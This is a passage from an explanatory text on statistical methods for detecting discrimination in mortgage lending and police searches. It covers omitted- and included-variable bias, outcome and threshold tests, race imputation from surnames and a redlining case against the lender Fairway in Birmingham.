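The most persistent criticism was that discrimination should have left minority borrowers with fewer defaults, yet foreclosure rates were similar in white and minority neighbourhoods. Browne and Tootell reply that average default rates are weak evidence of discrimination or its absence if the groups' risks differed to begin with. This is a general problem for outcome tests.

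These replies are convincing about the variables that critics named, but weaker about variables that nobody collected. A coefficient that holds up under every reanalysis of the same data might still change if someone added a new variable. Browne and Tootell answered that nobody had explained why the unrecorded details should be worse for minority applicants than for similar white ones, but in 1995 nobody had a good way to check whether they were.

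### What a missing variable does

The size of the error from a missing variable follows from a short calculation. Suppose the chance of denial, D, depends on recorded factors X, an unrecorded factor R and group membership G:

D = a + bX + dR + cG.

A regression that leaves out R attributes part of its effect to the group. The group coefficient becomes

c + d × Δ,

where Δ is how much more common R is in the group, among applicants who are alike in X. The extra term, d × Δ, is the omitted-variable bias.

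The regression can show a racial gap even at a lender that ignores race, so that c is zero, if the lender checks applicants' cash reserves and the records don't include them. For example, low reserves might raise the chance of denial by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If 30% of Black applicants have low reserves, against 20% of otherwise similar white applicants, the lender denies 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16% of the Black applicants and 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14% of the white ones, which appears in the regression as a two-point gap.

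The same error can also hide discrimination. If 20% of Black applicants had low reserves, compared with 30% of other applicants, a lender that raised Black applicants' chance of denial by two percentage points because of their race would show no racial gap.

An auditor can also use the formula to judge how large an omission would have to be to explain a gap. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, put the unexplained gap in the 1996 journal version of the Boston study at about eight points. An omitted factor worth 20 points could explain that gap only if it were 40 points more common in one group, among people who already match on debts and credit history. A difference that large is hard to believe for any single factor. The same factor could explain a two-point gap with a difference of only ten points, which is much more plausible.

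### Race-blind software as a check

Bhutta and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board and the Philadelphia Fed repeated the Boston analysis with confidential HMDA data from 2018 and 2019, covering nearly nine million applications for standard 30-year mortgages. Lenders had denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The researchers compared applicants with similar credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and loan-to-value ratios, and also controlled for income, loan size, lender, county and month. After these adjustments, denial rates were still higher than for white applicants by 2.0 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants. The published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), also reports unexplained gaps of one to two points.

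They also show how the gap between Black and white applicants shrinks as fields are added, using a slightly wider sample:

| Controls, added in turn | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 |
| Credit score | 5.0 |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.2 |
| Which lender | 2.7 |
| Census tract | 2.3 |

All the controls in the second row were available before 2018, so an auditor with only the older fields would have reported a gap of more than eight points. Of the controls added after that row, the credit score changes the gap the most, and the public file still omits it.

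This helps to explain why other recent estimates are higher. Bhutta and colleagues report that Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found denial gaps of seven to ten points without controlling for credit scores, and that Giacoletti and colleagues (2023) found a seven-point gap between Black and white applicants without controlling for credit scores or either ratio. Both are close to the 8.4 points in the table. But Giacoletti and colleagues attribute at least half of their gap to disparate treatment using evidence that doesn't depend on the controls, namely racial differences in when loans close within the month. If this timing reflects loan officers' discretion and has little to do with applicants' finances, the missing credit score is a weaker objection. Half of seven points is more than the whole gap that Bhutta and colleagues leave unexplained, so the two studies conflict.

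Bhutta and colleagues could check for omitted variables in a way the Boston researchers could not. Most lenders run applications through automated underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, or from the Federal Housing Administration, which insures them. The software recommends for or against approval. It is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but it uses facts missing from the HMDA file, such as cash reserves and the length of the credit history.

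The researchers ran the same regression on the software's recommendations. The software has no access to race, so any gap that remains after the controls must come from something the HMDA file leaves out. A gap of 1.5 points remained for Black applicants. The unrecorded details are therefore somewhat worse for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded details, which is the reason Browne and Tootell had asked for. The gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

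Subtracting the 1.5 from the lenders' 2.0 does not isolate discrimination, because the lender regression already controls for the software's recommendation. Missing facts can therefore explain what is left only if lenders weigh them more heavily than the software does or consider other facts as well. Many lenders do set standards tougher than the software's, known in the industry as overlays.

To see whether overlays mattered, Bhutta and colleagues measured the strictness of the 100 largest lenders by how readily each denied white applicants with given characteristics, which kept the lender's treatment of minorities out of the measure. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with correlations of 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 in the most lenient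 third. The strict lenders' applicants did not look riskier in the recorded fields or by the software's assessment. Stricter lenders also had fewer borrowers who fell behind on government-backed loans, even after controls for recorded risk.

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unrecorded risk explains at least part of the remaining gap. The evidence for this is good, but it would not show that unrecorded risk explains the whole gap. A lender with more requirements finds more flaws. If it overlooks them more readily for white applicants, as Munnell and colleagues suspected in Boston, its gap will grow with its strictness, as it would if hidden risk were the cause. The software gives little sign of hidden risk among Hispanic and Asian applicants. Lenders often attribute these applicants' extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, but poor service could cause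 the same problems. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly ten percentage points more likely than comparable white borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays.

Bhutta and colleagues found that online lenders, which rely less on human judgement, had an unexplained gap for Black applicants 1.9 points larger than other lenders did. They take this as a sign that prejudiced staff are not behind the gaps. This is less reassuring to someone auditing a model, because its objective can disadvantage a group even if nobody at the company is prejudiced.

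The same kind of regression works for prices. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid interest rates 0.10 and 0.12 percentage points higher than white borrowers did, but controlling for risk reduced the differences to 0.01 and 0.02 points.

### Controlling for too much

Missing variables cause false accusations, but controlling for every variable in the file can hide the penalty the auditor is looking for. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants live in Eastside, that 80% of Eastside applicants and 20% of the others are Black, and that the groups are otherwise alike. Because of a hidden penalty on Eastside addresses, the lender denies 46% of applicants there and 40% elsewhere. It therefore denies 44.8% of Black applicants and 41.2% of white applicants, a gap of 3.6 points. If the auditor adds address to the regression, the race coefficient falls to zero, because Black and white applicants from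 the same area are denied at the same rate. The address coefficient still shows the six-point difference, but an auditor who reads only the race coefficient will clear the lender.

A regression can hide discrimination if it controls for a factor that isn't a legitimate qualification. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. He illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the company look better by treating the disputed requirement as a legitimate qualification.

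Leaving out the address doesn't solve the problem either. The lender that loses 9 on an Eastside default has a financial reason to consider the district, but without the address, it would look as if the lender were penalizing Black applicants for their race. Choosing the controls therefore requires a judgment about what the lender may legitimately consider, which can't be determined from the data.

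Jung and colleagues propose to let each variable count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to depend on. Their risk-adjusted regression has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's risk μ. For a lender this would be the chance of default if it made the loan.
2. Regress the decision on group membership and μ alone, in the form log odds of the decision = θ × group + g(μ), where g is a flexible curve.
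3. Recalculate θ on the assumption that decision-makers also saw some unrecorded fact, to see how strong its influence would have to be to overturn the result.

The method was tested on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they have stopped if they think the person is armed, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

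| Comparison with white pedestrians | Odds of a frisk, Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 times |
| All recorded variables | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk only | About 2 times |

Controlling for every recorded variable removed most of the racial disparity in frisks, partly because the records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but barely predicted whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for the risk that someone had a weapon made the disparity larger than in the raw data, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people). The disparities persisted when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon.

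θ can be large even when nobody used race. Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk, and the risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white pedestrians, because the simulated officers responded to things that did not predict weapons. The method therefore measures disparate impact. The regression with every control, which correctly found almost no racial difference in the simulation, is closer to a test of disparate treatment.

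The method is harder to apply to loans. A lender observes repayment only for the people it approved, so the auditor must estimate μ for refused applicants from approved applicants with similar records. If the lender refused people for good reasons that it did not record, these estimates make the refused applicants look safer than they were.

Even with perfect estimates, the method would flag the Eastside lender whether it had a hidden penalty, underestimated repayment or lost more on defaults. Jung and colleagues suggest replacing risk with a fuller measure of the decision's value where risk alone is too crude. Using expected profit would clear a lender that lost more on defaults, but it would not distinguish a hidden penalty from underestimated repayment.

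### When the records omit race

All of these regressions need to know each applicant's group. Even in the HMDA data that Bhutta and colleagues used, 13% of applications had no recorded race, and US rules generally stop lenders from asking about it for other kinds of consumer loan, such as car loans. Analysts then estimate it, usually with a method called Bayesian improved surname geocoding. They start with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group, and update it with the neighbourhood:

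P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race).

Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The analyst can assign the applicant to the more likely group, or include the applicant in both groups, with a weight of 0.67 in the Black group and 0.33 in the white group.

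Either choice can bias the result, and the direction depends on how the lender behaves. Take Eastside again, with half of the applicants and the same 80% and 20% shares of Black applicants, and suppose for simplicity that the auditor has only addresses. The table gives the gap in denial rates, in points, that the auditor would calculate for three lenders:

| What the lender does | True gap | Likelier group | Weighted by probability |
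|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 20% in Eastside and 10% elsewhere, whatever the applicant's race | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Has the same totals in each area, but denies Black applicants 5 points more often than their white neighbours | 9.2 | 10 | 6 |
| Denies 18% of Black and 8% of white applicants, wherever they live | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |

Assigning each applicant to the more likely racial group exaggerates the gap at the first lender, because it counts every Eastside denial as a Black applicant's. It understates the gap at the lender that discriminates purely by race, because the mislabelled applicants make the two groups' denial rates look more similar. Weighting by probability is accurate only when the lender treats neighbours of different races alike, and whether it does is part of what the auditor wants to find out.

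Each method also gives the same estimate for the first two lenders, although only one of them ignores race within each area. Adding surnames would help only as far as they distinguish Black from white applicants in the same neighbourhood. To tell the lenders apart reliably, the auditor would need self-reported race for at least a sample of applicants in each area.

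## Tests based on how approved cases turn out

A fair-lending regression has to include everything the lender legitimately considered, and an outside auditor rarely has all of that information. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision instead. If a lender holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who get loans will be unusually safe borrowers and should repay more often than others. An outcome test compares repayment rates between groups of approved applicants, so it requires only each borrower's group and whether the borrower repaid.

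The lender with the hidden Eastside penalty requires a p of 0.9 there and 0.8 elsewhere. If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 in both areas, the lender approves 20% of Eastside applicants, who repay 95% of the time, and 40% of other applicants, who repay 90% of the time. The approval rates alone could mean that Eastside applicants are worse risks. The repayment rates count against that explanation, even if the lender used facts that the log omits.

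The test also gives more direct evidence of the objective than approval rates do. A lender that cares only about profit from repayment would use one threshold for everyone. It would not refuse an applicant with a 0.85 chance of repaying in one district while accepting one with a 0.8 chance in another, because it would earn more by swapping them. If a lender uses two thresholds, it is giving up money for some other purpose, or it has misjudged the risks, or repayment isn't a good measure of its profit.

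### Average and marginal borrowers

Becker's argument is about applicants at the threshold, but a repayment rate averages over everyone above it, a problem called infra-marginality. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a lender that approves anyone at least 50% likely to repay, whatever their group. In one group 71% of borrowers repay and in the other 64%, because the first group has more applicants far above the threshold. The outcome test would find discrimination against the first group, although the lender applies the same threshold to both.

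Infra-marginality can also hide a penalty. Suppose every Eastside borrower has a p of 0.91, while a quarter of borrowers elsewhere have 0.8 and the rest 0.98. Eastside borrowers repay 91% of the time and the others 93.5%, so the lender appears to favour Eastside even though it is avoiding the district. Critics of the Boston mortgage study faced the same problem when they treated similar foreclosure rates as evidence that lenders had not discriminated.

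The test should compare marginal applicants, the ones the lender was only just willing to approve. At the Eastside lender, they repay 90% of the time in Eastside and 80% elsewhere, however many safer applicants each area has. But the log doesn't contain p, so an auditor can't tell from it which applicants were marginal. Lee, Pai and Vohra also note that identifying the marginal person can be difficult in practice. An auditor who estimates p from the recorded fields will mistake some applicants who were well above the cutoff for marginal ones.

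Outcome tests are easier to apply to ranked lists, because each candidate can be compared with a neighbour. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares how candidates in adjacent positions turn out. A ranker that sorts only by expected outcome should not place candidates from one group above neighbours who do better on average. A small bias can still go unnoticed when the higher candidate is better by more than the bias. This is less likely in long lists, where neighbours tend to be closer in quality. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours differ by about 0.09 on average in a list of ten and by about 0.01 in a list of a hundred.

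### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, try to estimate the thresholds themselves. They study police searches of stopped drivers. An officer searches a driver who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband, so discrimination against a group here means a lower threshold for that group. The search rate is the share of drivers above the threshold. The hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband, which equals the average risk of the drivers above the threshold.

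Search rates and hit rates don't determine the search threshold. In a hypothetical example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be discrimination against red drivers. If risk varies more among blue drivers, the same figures fit equally well with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would be discrimination against blue drivers.

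The threshold test gets around this by analysing many police departments together:

1. Describe the risks of each racial group in each department with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 set by its average and by how tightly the risks cluster.
2. Assume that each of these two parameters combines a component for the group with a component for the department.
3. Give each group its own threshold in each department, and assume that officers search exactly those drivers who exceed it.
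4. Estimate the distributions and thresholds together from the search and hit rates, using prior assumptions that pull the estimates for small departments towards the average.

Four groups and 100 departments give 800 observed rates. Without restrictions, the distributions and thresholds would have 1,200 unknowns, but the assumption in step 2 reduces these to 606.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

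| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Hit rates alone would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers, but the estimated threshold for searching them is close to that for white drivers. In Raleigh, hit rates were 16% for Black drivers and 13% for white drivers, which suggests that police searched white drivers too readily. The threshold test found the reverse, with thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under the test's model, the hit rate is higher for Black drivers because a larger share of them had a high chance of carrying contraband. This is plausible, since searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as likely in stops of Black drivers.

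The lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers persisted when Simoiu and colleagues analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds barely differed, as expected. But the records didn't show what offence an officer suspected. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in some groups, that could explain the different thresholds.

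Jung and colleagues object that the answer depends partly on the priors and the assumed form of the model. In the example of the red and blue drivers, changing the shape of one curve reverses the accusation. An auditor should therefore rerun the test under many assumptions. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel made this more practical in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2018) by replacing the beta distributions with curves that are easier to compute. Their version ran more than 75 times faster on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York. Someone auditing a single lender would also need separate branches or markets to take the place of the police departments.

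### Combining approval and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler test, which they call robust. It finds discrimination against a group only if the group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The auditor needs only these two rates for each group.

The test is guaranteed to be right under one main condition, which is that the group's share of the applicants at each p only rises or only falls as p rises. One group is then safer throughout, meaning that a larger share of its members are above any given threshold and those members have a higher average p. Under a single threshold, the safer group would have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. If a group has a lower approval rate but a higher repayment rate, neither a shared threshold nor one that favoured the group can explain it, so the lender must be holding that group to a higher standard.

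The test correctly flags the Eastside lender in the first example, where approval rates were 20% and 40% and repayment rates 95% and 90%. In the example with repayment rates of 71% and 64%, the group with better repayment also gets more loans, so the test is inconclusive, as it is whenever one group is higher on both rates. The lender may still be using different thresholds, if the difference between them is too small to outweigh the groups' difference in risk. In North Carolina, search and hit rates both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one. They conflicted in the other 42, including Raleigh.

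The condition fails if a lender can judge risk much more precisely in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example of a lender that applies a single 50% threshold to both groups. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and the approved applicants repay at rates of 62% and 67%, respectively. The robust test would wrongly flag this lender. This could be a problem in lending if one group has long credit histories and the other has little on file.

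Gaebler and Goel checked how often the condition holds by estimating risks in data on online loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police searches. It held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds. When the robust test gave a conclusive result, it was nearly always right, but the ordinary outcome test often found discrimination against the group that the simulated decisions favoured. These results are encouraging, but the risk estimates lacked some of what the real decision-makers knew, and unrecorded knowledge is one thing that could make the condition fail.

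They also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

### When repayment is a poor measure of profit

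An outcome test based on profit instead of repayment would show whether a higher threshold in Eastside only reflects larger losses on defaults there. If the lender loses 9 on an Eastside default, its marginal loan there earns 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, the same as its marginal loans elsewhere. If the cause is instead a hidden penalty or underestimated repayment, and a default loses only 4, the marginal Eastside loan earns 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5.

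Default is an especially poor measure of profit when the government guarantees the loan. With a full guarantee, the example lender would gain 1 on each repaid loan and lose nothing on a default, so it would profit from approving anyone who met the guarantor's rules. Differences in default rates would then reflect those rules and the people who met them, and be weak evidence of any threshold of the lender's own. Researchers have nevertheless run outcome tests on government-insured mortgages. Gaebler and Goel cite one, a 1998 study by Berkovec and colleagues, as an example of a study that did not report approval rates alongside the outcomes.

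Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, measured profit directly, using monthly repayments on 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender's automated system had approved and priced in 2019. If a lender cares only about expected profit and faces strong competition, it should price every loan to earn the same expected return. Average returns should then be similar across groups even if the groups' risks differ, which reduces the problem of infra-marginality.

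The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. The lender therefore charged women more than their actual risk warranted, and Black borrowers less.

The lender's return targets don't explain the gaps. It wanted higher returns from riskier borrowers, but its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, which would have produced the opposite gaps. Differences in how borrowers shopped for loans did not seem to explain the gaps either. Coots and colleagues then built their own risk model from the lender's inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. They couldn't see the lender's own risk scores, but its loans showed the same pattern. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers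 defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. An outsider with data on interest rates and defaults could run this check.

The extra return on women's loans is therefore weak evidence that the lender set out to overcharge women, since a model that never saw gender could produce it by mistake. A lender that charged more to people who seemed unlikely to compare offers could also show a similar gap. The test can also miss discrimination in approvals. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse a random subset of minority applicants, treat the rest fairly and still pass the test.

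### Random assignment to strict and lenient deciders

Random assignment sometimes lets an auditor estimate how often marginal borrowers default. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers. The strict officer approves 60% of applicants, and 3% of all the applicants assigned to that officer get a loan and default. The lenient officer approves 70%, and 5% of all the applicants assigned to that officer get a loan and default. Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants alike, so the lenient officer's extra approvals, 10% of applicants, account for the extra defaults, 2% of applicants, which means that one in five of these marginal borrowers defaults. The auditor can repeat the calculation for each group and compare the results.

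This assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, and that the officers affect repayment only through approval. The second assumption can fail even when assignment is random. *Leniency Designs* (2025) gives the example of patent examiners, who differ in how quickly they review applications as well as how many they approve. Loan officers who also set interest rates would cause a similar problem.

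Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender whose examiners could approve or refuse a loan but not change its terms. The lender assigned new applicants to examiners by blind rotation within each branch and nationality. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more long-run profit than marginal native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants brought in £347 more than younger ones. Profits from marginal male and female applicants did not differ significantly.

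These gaps, which look like prejudice, disappeared when Dobbie and colleagues tested short-run default, the outcome the lender used to evaluate its examiners. The examiners' decisions closely matched a rule for minimising short-run default but did not match one for maximising long-run profit, the firm's preferred measure. Immigrant and older applicants lost out because they were more likely to default early than other applicants who were just as profitable in the long run. Dobbie and colleagues could tell from the records which of the two objectives the decisions served because they had data on both outcomes and knew how the firm judged its staff.

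Random assignment can also help with the missing outcomes of people who were refused, a problem that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls selective labels. The usual remedy, predicting those outcomes from approved cases, has the same weakness here as in risk-adjusted regression.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) avoids relying on such predictions. It studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again, and nobody could observe what detained defendants would have done. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so if a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. No judge did, so the researchers extended the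 trend in misconduct rates across judges to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

These estimates make it possible to compare defendants who would have behaved alike. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants: 20.4% of all white defendants were released and then committed misconduct, and 56.3% were released and complied. Since an estimated 65.4% of white defendants would have complied if released, judges released about 86% of that group. The same calculation for Black defendants gives about 82%.

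The full analysis also covers defendants who would have committed misconduct, and adjusts for court and time. Release rates for white and Black defendants differed by 6.8 percentage points overall, and by 4.2 points (62% of the overall gap) among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The result depends on the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone, but a modest error in that extrapolation wouldn't overturn it. If the white estimate stayed the same, the Black misconduct rate would have to be 51.6% for the gap to vanish.

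Arnold and colleagues also explain that a comparison of marginal cases can miss a model's use of race. Suppose a lender's model uses race to predict repayment, predicts accurately, and approves every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. Marginal borrowers of every race then repay 80% of the time, and the lender passes the outcome test despite using race. Passing the test can support the claim that the model is optimized for repayment, but it can't show that the model's method is lawful.

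These designs are harder to use on a deployed model, which usually applies the same rule to everyone. An auditor might find a substitute if the operator had randomly assigned applicants to two versions of the model with different thresholds and the log recorded which version decided each case. A threshold that changed over time is less useful, because the applicants may have changed too.

### When the decision serves more than one aim

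An outcome test can mislead even when the marginal applicants are known. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024) show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that these tests are logically invalid if the link between outcomes and decisions is loose enough. For example, Lender B secretly profits from late fees and approves an applicant when 10p − 9 + 5q is at least 0, where p is the chance of repayment and q is the chance of paying late. If marginal applicants in Eastside have a q of 0.3 and those elsewhere have a q of 0.1, their repayment rates are 75% and 85%. The test would indicate that B favours Eastside, although B never looks at the address.

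That verdict is wrong about Eastside, but the gap is still evidence against B's declared objective. Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows that such tests can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome it is supposed to pursue. The tests can't distinguish inaccurate predictions from the pursuit of a different outcome. If the log includes late fees, the auditor can add them to the profit on each loan. B's marginal loans would then break even in both areas, which would suggest that the fees explain the gap.

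## Redlining investigations and missing applicants

Regressions and outcome tests both use data only on people who applied. Suppose the example lender drops its Eastside penalty, uses the 0.8 cut-off everywhere, and stops advertising in Eastside instead. Only 60 residents apply in a year, down from 300. The lender approves 40% of them, as it does elsewhere, and they repay as reliably as its other borrowers. A regression would show no gap in approval rates, and an outcome test would show no difference in repayment. Yet the lender now makes 24 loans in Eastside, down from the 60 it made under the penalty, when it approved 20% of 300 applicants.

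Staff can also discourage people from applying at all. Munnell and colleagues mention that bank examiners worried about this kind of informal screening. The log then shows only a low count of Eastside applications, which could equally mean that few homes there came up for sale. To tell the difference, the auditor needs an outside estimate of how many applications there should have been.

### Lending compared with housing

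Bradbury, Case and Dunham made such an estimate from the housing stock in a 1989 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They divided the number of mortgages in each neighbourhood by the number of owner-occupied homes. After they allowed for income, wealth and other economic factors, the ratio was 24% lower in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones.

This method counts people who never applied, but it can't show why they didn't. Munnell and colleagues explain that the data could not separate the role of lenders from the roles of buyers, sellers, developers, estate agents, appraisers and insurers. For example, residents of Black neighbourhoods may have bought homes less often and so needed fewer mortgages. Munnell and colleagues also noted that earlier studies tended to find redlining when they measured the amount of lending in an area, but found no conclusive evidence when they compared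 loan terms.

Newer figures have the same problem. WBUR's *Boston gets billions in home loans* (2022) reports that some lenders made more than 20 times as many loans in white areas of Boston as in Black areas, but lists housing turnover, new construction and property values among the possible reasons.

### Separating the applicant from the neighbourhood

Tootell (1996), in *Redlining in Boston*, used the application records from the 1992 Boston study to ask whether lenders objected to the applicant or to the neighbourhood. He counted a census tract as a minority tract if more than 30% of its residents were Black or Hispanic, which applied to 63 of 524 tracts. Denial rates were higher for minority applicants and in minority tracts:

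| Applicants | White tracts | Minority tracts |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 17% |
| Black or Hispanic | 24% | 33% |

Tootell found that denial rates were about six percentage points higher in minority tracts when he controlled for finances and credit history but not for the applicant's race. When he added race, the neighbourhood effect fell to about two points and was no longer statistically significant, while the race effect was about seven points. He could separate the two effects because well over half of the minority applicants wanted homes in white areas. He concluded that lenders were discriminating against minority applicants wherever they applied, and that the evidence for redlining was weak.

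The evidence for redlining is weak, but the data don't rule it out. The two-point estimate has a standard error of about two points, so the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for minority tracts to a six-point penalty. Only 58 white applicants in the sample had chosen homes in minority tracts.

Tootell also found a less direct form of redlining. Lenders were more likely to require mortgage insurance in minority tracts, even after he controlled for other factors. The insurance raised the cost of the loan, and applicants whom the insurer refused almost never got the loan. When Tootell attributed those refusals to lenders, the neighbourhood effect rose to five points, just short of statistical significance.

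Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, points out that application records let researchers avoid the problem of differences in demand between areas. But they do so by leaving out everyone who didn't apply, so Tootell's result can't rule out that lenders avoided some areas by not advertising there any more. Jim Campen, who wrote annual reports on Boston's mortgage lending, thought this was the larger problem. "The main thing is not denials in these neighborhoods, it's the lack of applications," he told Banker & Tradesman, a trade newspaper.

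### How US agencies look for missing applicants

US agencies estimate the missing applications by looking at what other lenders received. The examination procedures that bank regulators share, which the FDIC (the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) publishes, treat redlining as a form of disparate treatment. In practice an investigation runs roughly like this:

1. Define the market as the area where the lender advertised and lent, plus anywhere it could reasonably have been expected to. Check for minority areas just outside the lender's own boundary.
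2. Identify the minority areas, often the tracts where minority residents are a majority, and estimate the demand for credit there from homeownership, house values, incomes and other lenders' applications. If there is little demand, stop.
3. Count the lender's applications and loans from those tracts, and compare their share of its business with the share at similar lenders, known as peers.
4. Ask the lender to explain any shortfall, and test the explanation elsewhere. A lender that blames low house values should also have stayed out of white areas with low house values.
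5. Look for corroboration in branch locations, marketing, withdrawn applications and interviews with people such as estate agents and housing counsellors.

The boundary in step 1 can itself be evidence. Banks designate an "assessment area" under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to make them serve their local communities. RISMedia (2024) reports complaints that some lenders had excluded every majority-Black and Hispanic tract from theirs. An auditor who accepted such a boundary would have none of those tracts to examine.

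Under the FDIC procedures, peer comparisons are "insufficient by themselves" to prove redlining, and a lender cannot excuse its absence from an area by pointing out that its competitors are absent too. Peers are a poor benchmark where the whole market avoids a district, because if every lender receives 2% of its applications from Eastside, none has a shortfall relative to its peers.

### Fairway in Birmingham

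In October 2024 the CFPB and the Justice Department sued Fairway, a mortgage company that had been among the five largest lenders by applications in Birmingham, Alabama. CFPB's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024) covers the six-county metropolitan area, all of which Fairway claimed to serve. Of its 245 populated tracts, 81 were majority-Black. The figures are for 2018 to 2022:

| | Fairway | Peers |
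|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,247 | 70,712 |
| Share from majority-Black tracts | 3.7% | 12.2% |
| Share from tracts more than 80% Black | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Loans | 7,913 | 43,371 |
| Share in majority-Black tracts | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Black share of applicants in majority-Black tracts | 41.4% | 76.7% |

At its peers' rate, Fairway would have received about 1,250 applications from majority-Black tracts. It received about 380, so roughly 870 were missing.

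An ordinary decision log would reveal little of this. By the same figures, Fairway made about 69 loans per 100 applications in majority-Black tracts and 78 elsewhere, a gap of nine. Its peers made 51 and 63, a gap of twelve. An auditor who compared only application outcomes would have found Fairway slightly more even-handed than its peers.

As corroboration, the agencies noted that all of Fairway's offices were in majority-white areas. In 2016 Fairway had moved its main office out of Jefferson County, which contains every majority-Black tract in the metropolitan area. Less than 3% of the more than 20,000 advertisements it mailed to identified addresses went to majority-Black areas, and less than 3% of its referrals came from estate agents and other sources there. Fairway had itself monitored its redlining risk every year since at least 2017. In emails, a leading loan officer called Ensley,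 a district that is more than 80% Black, "the GHETTO". Fairway received no applications from Ensley between 2018 and 2021.

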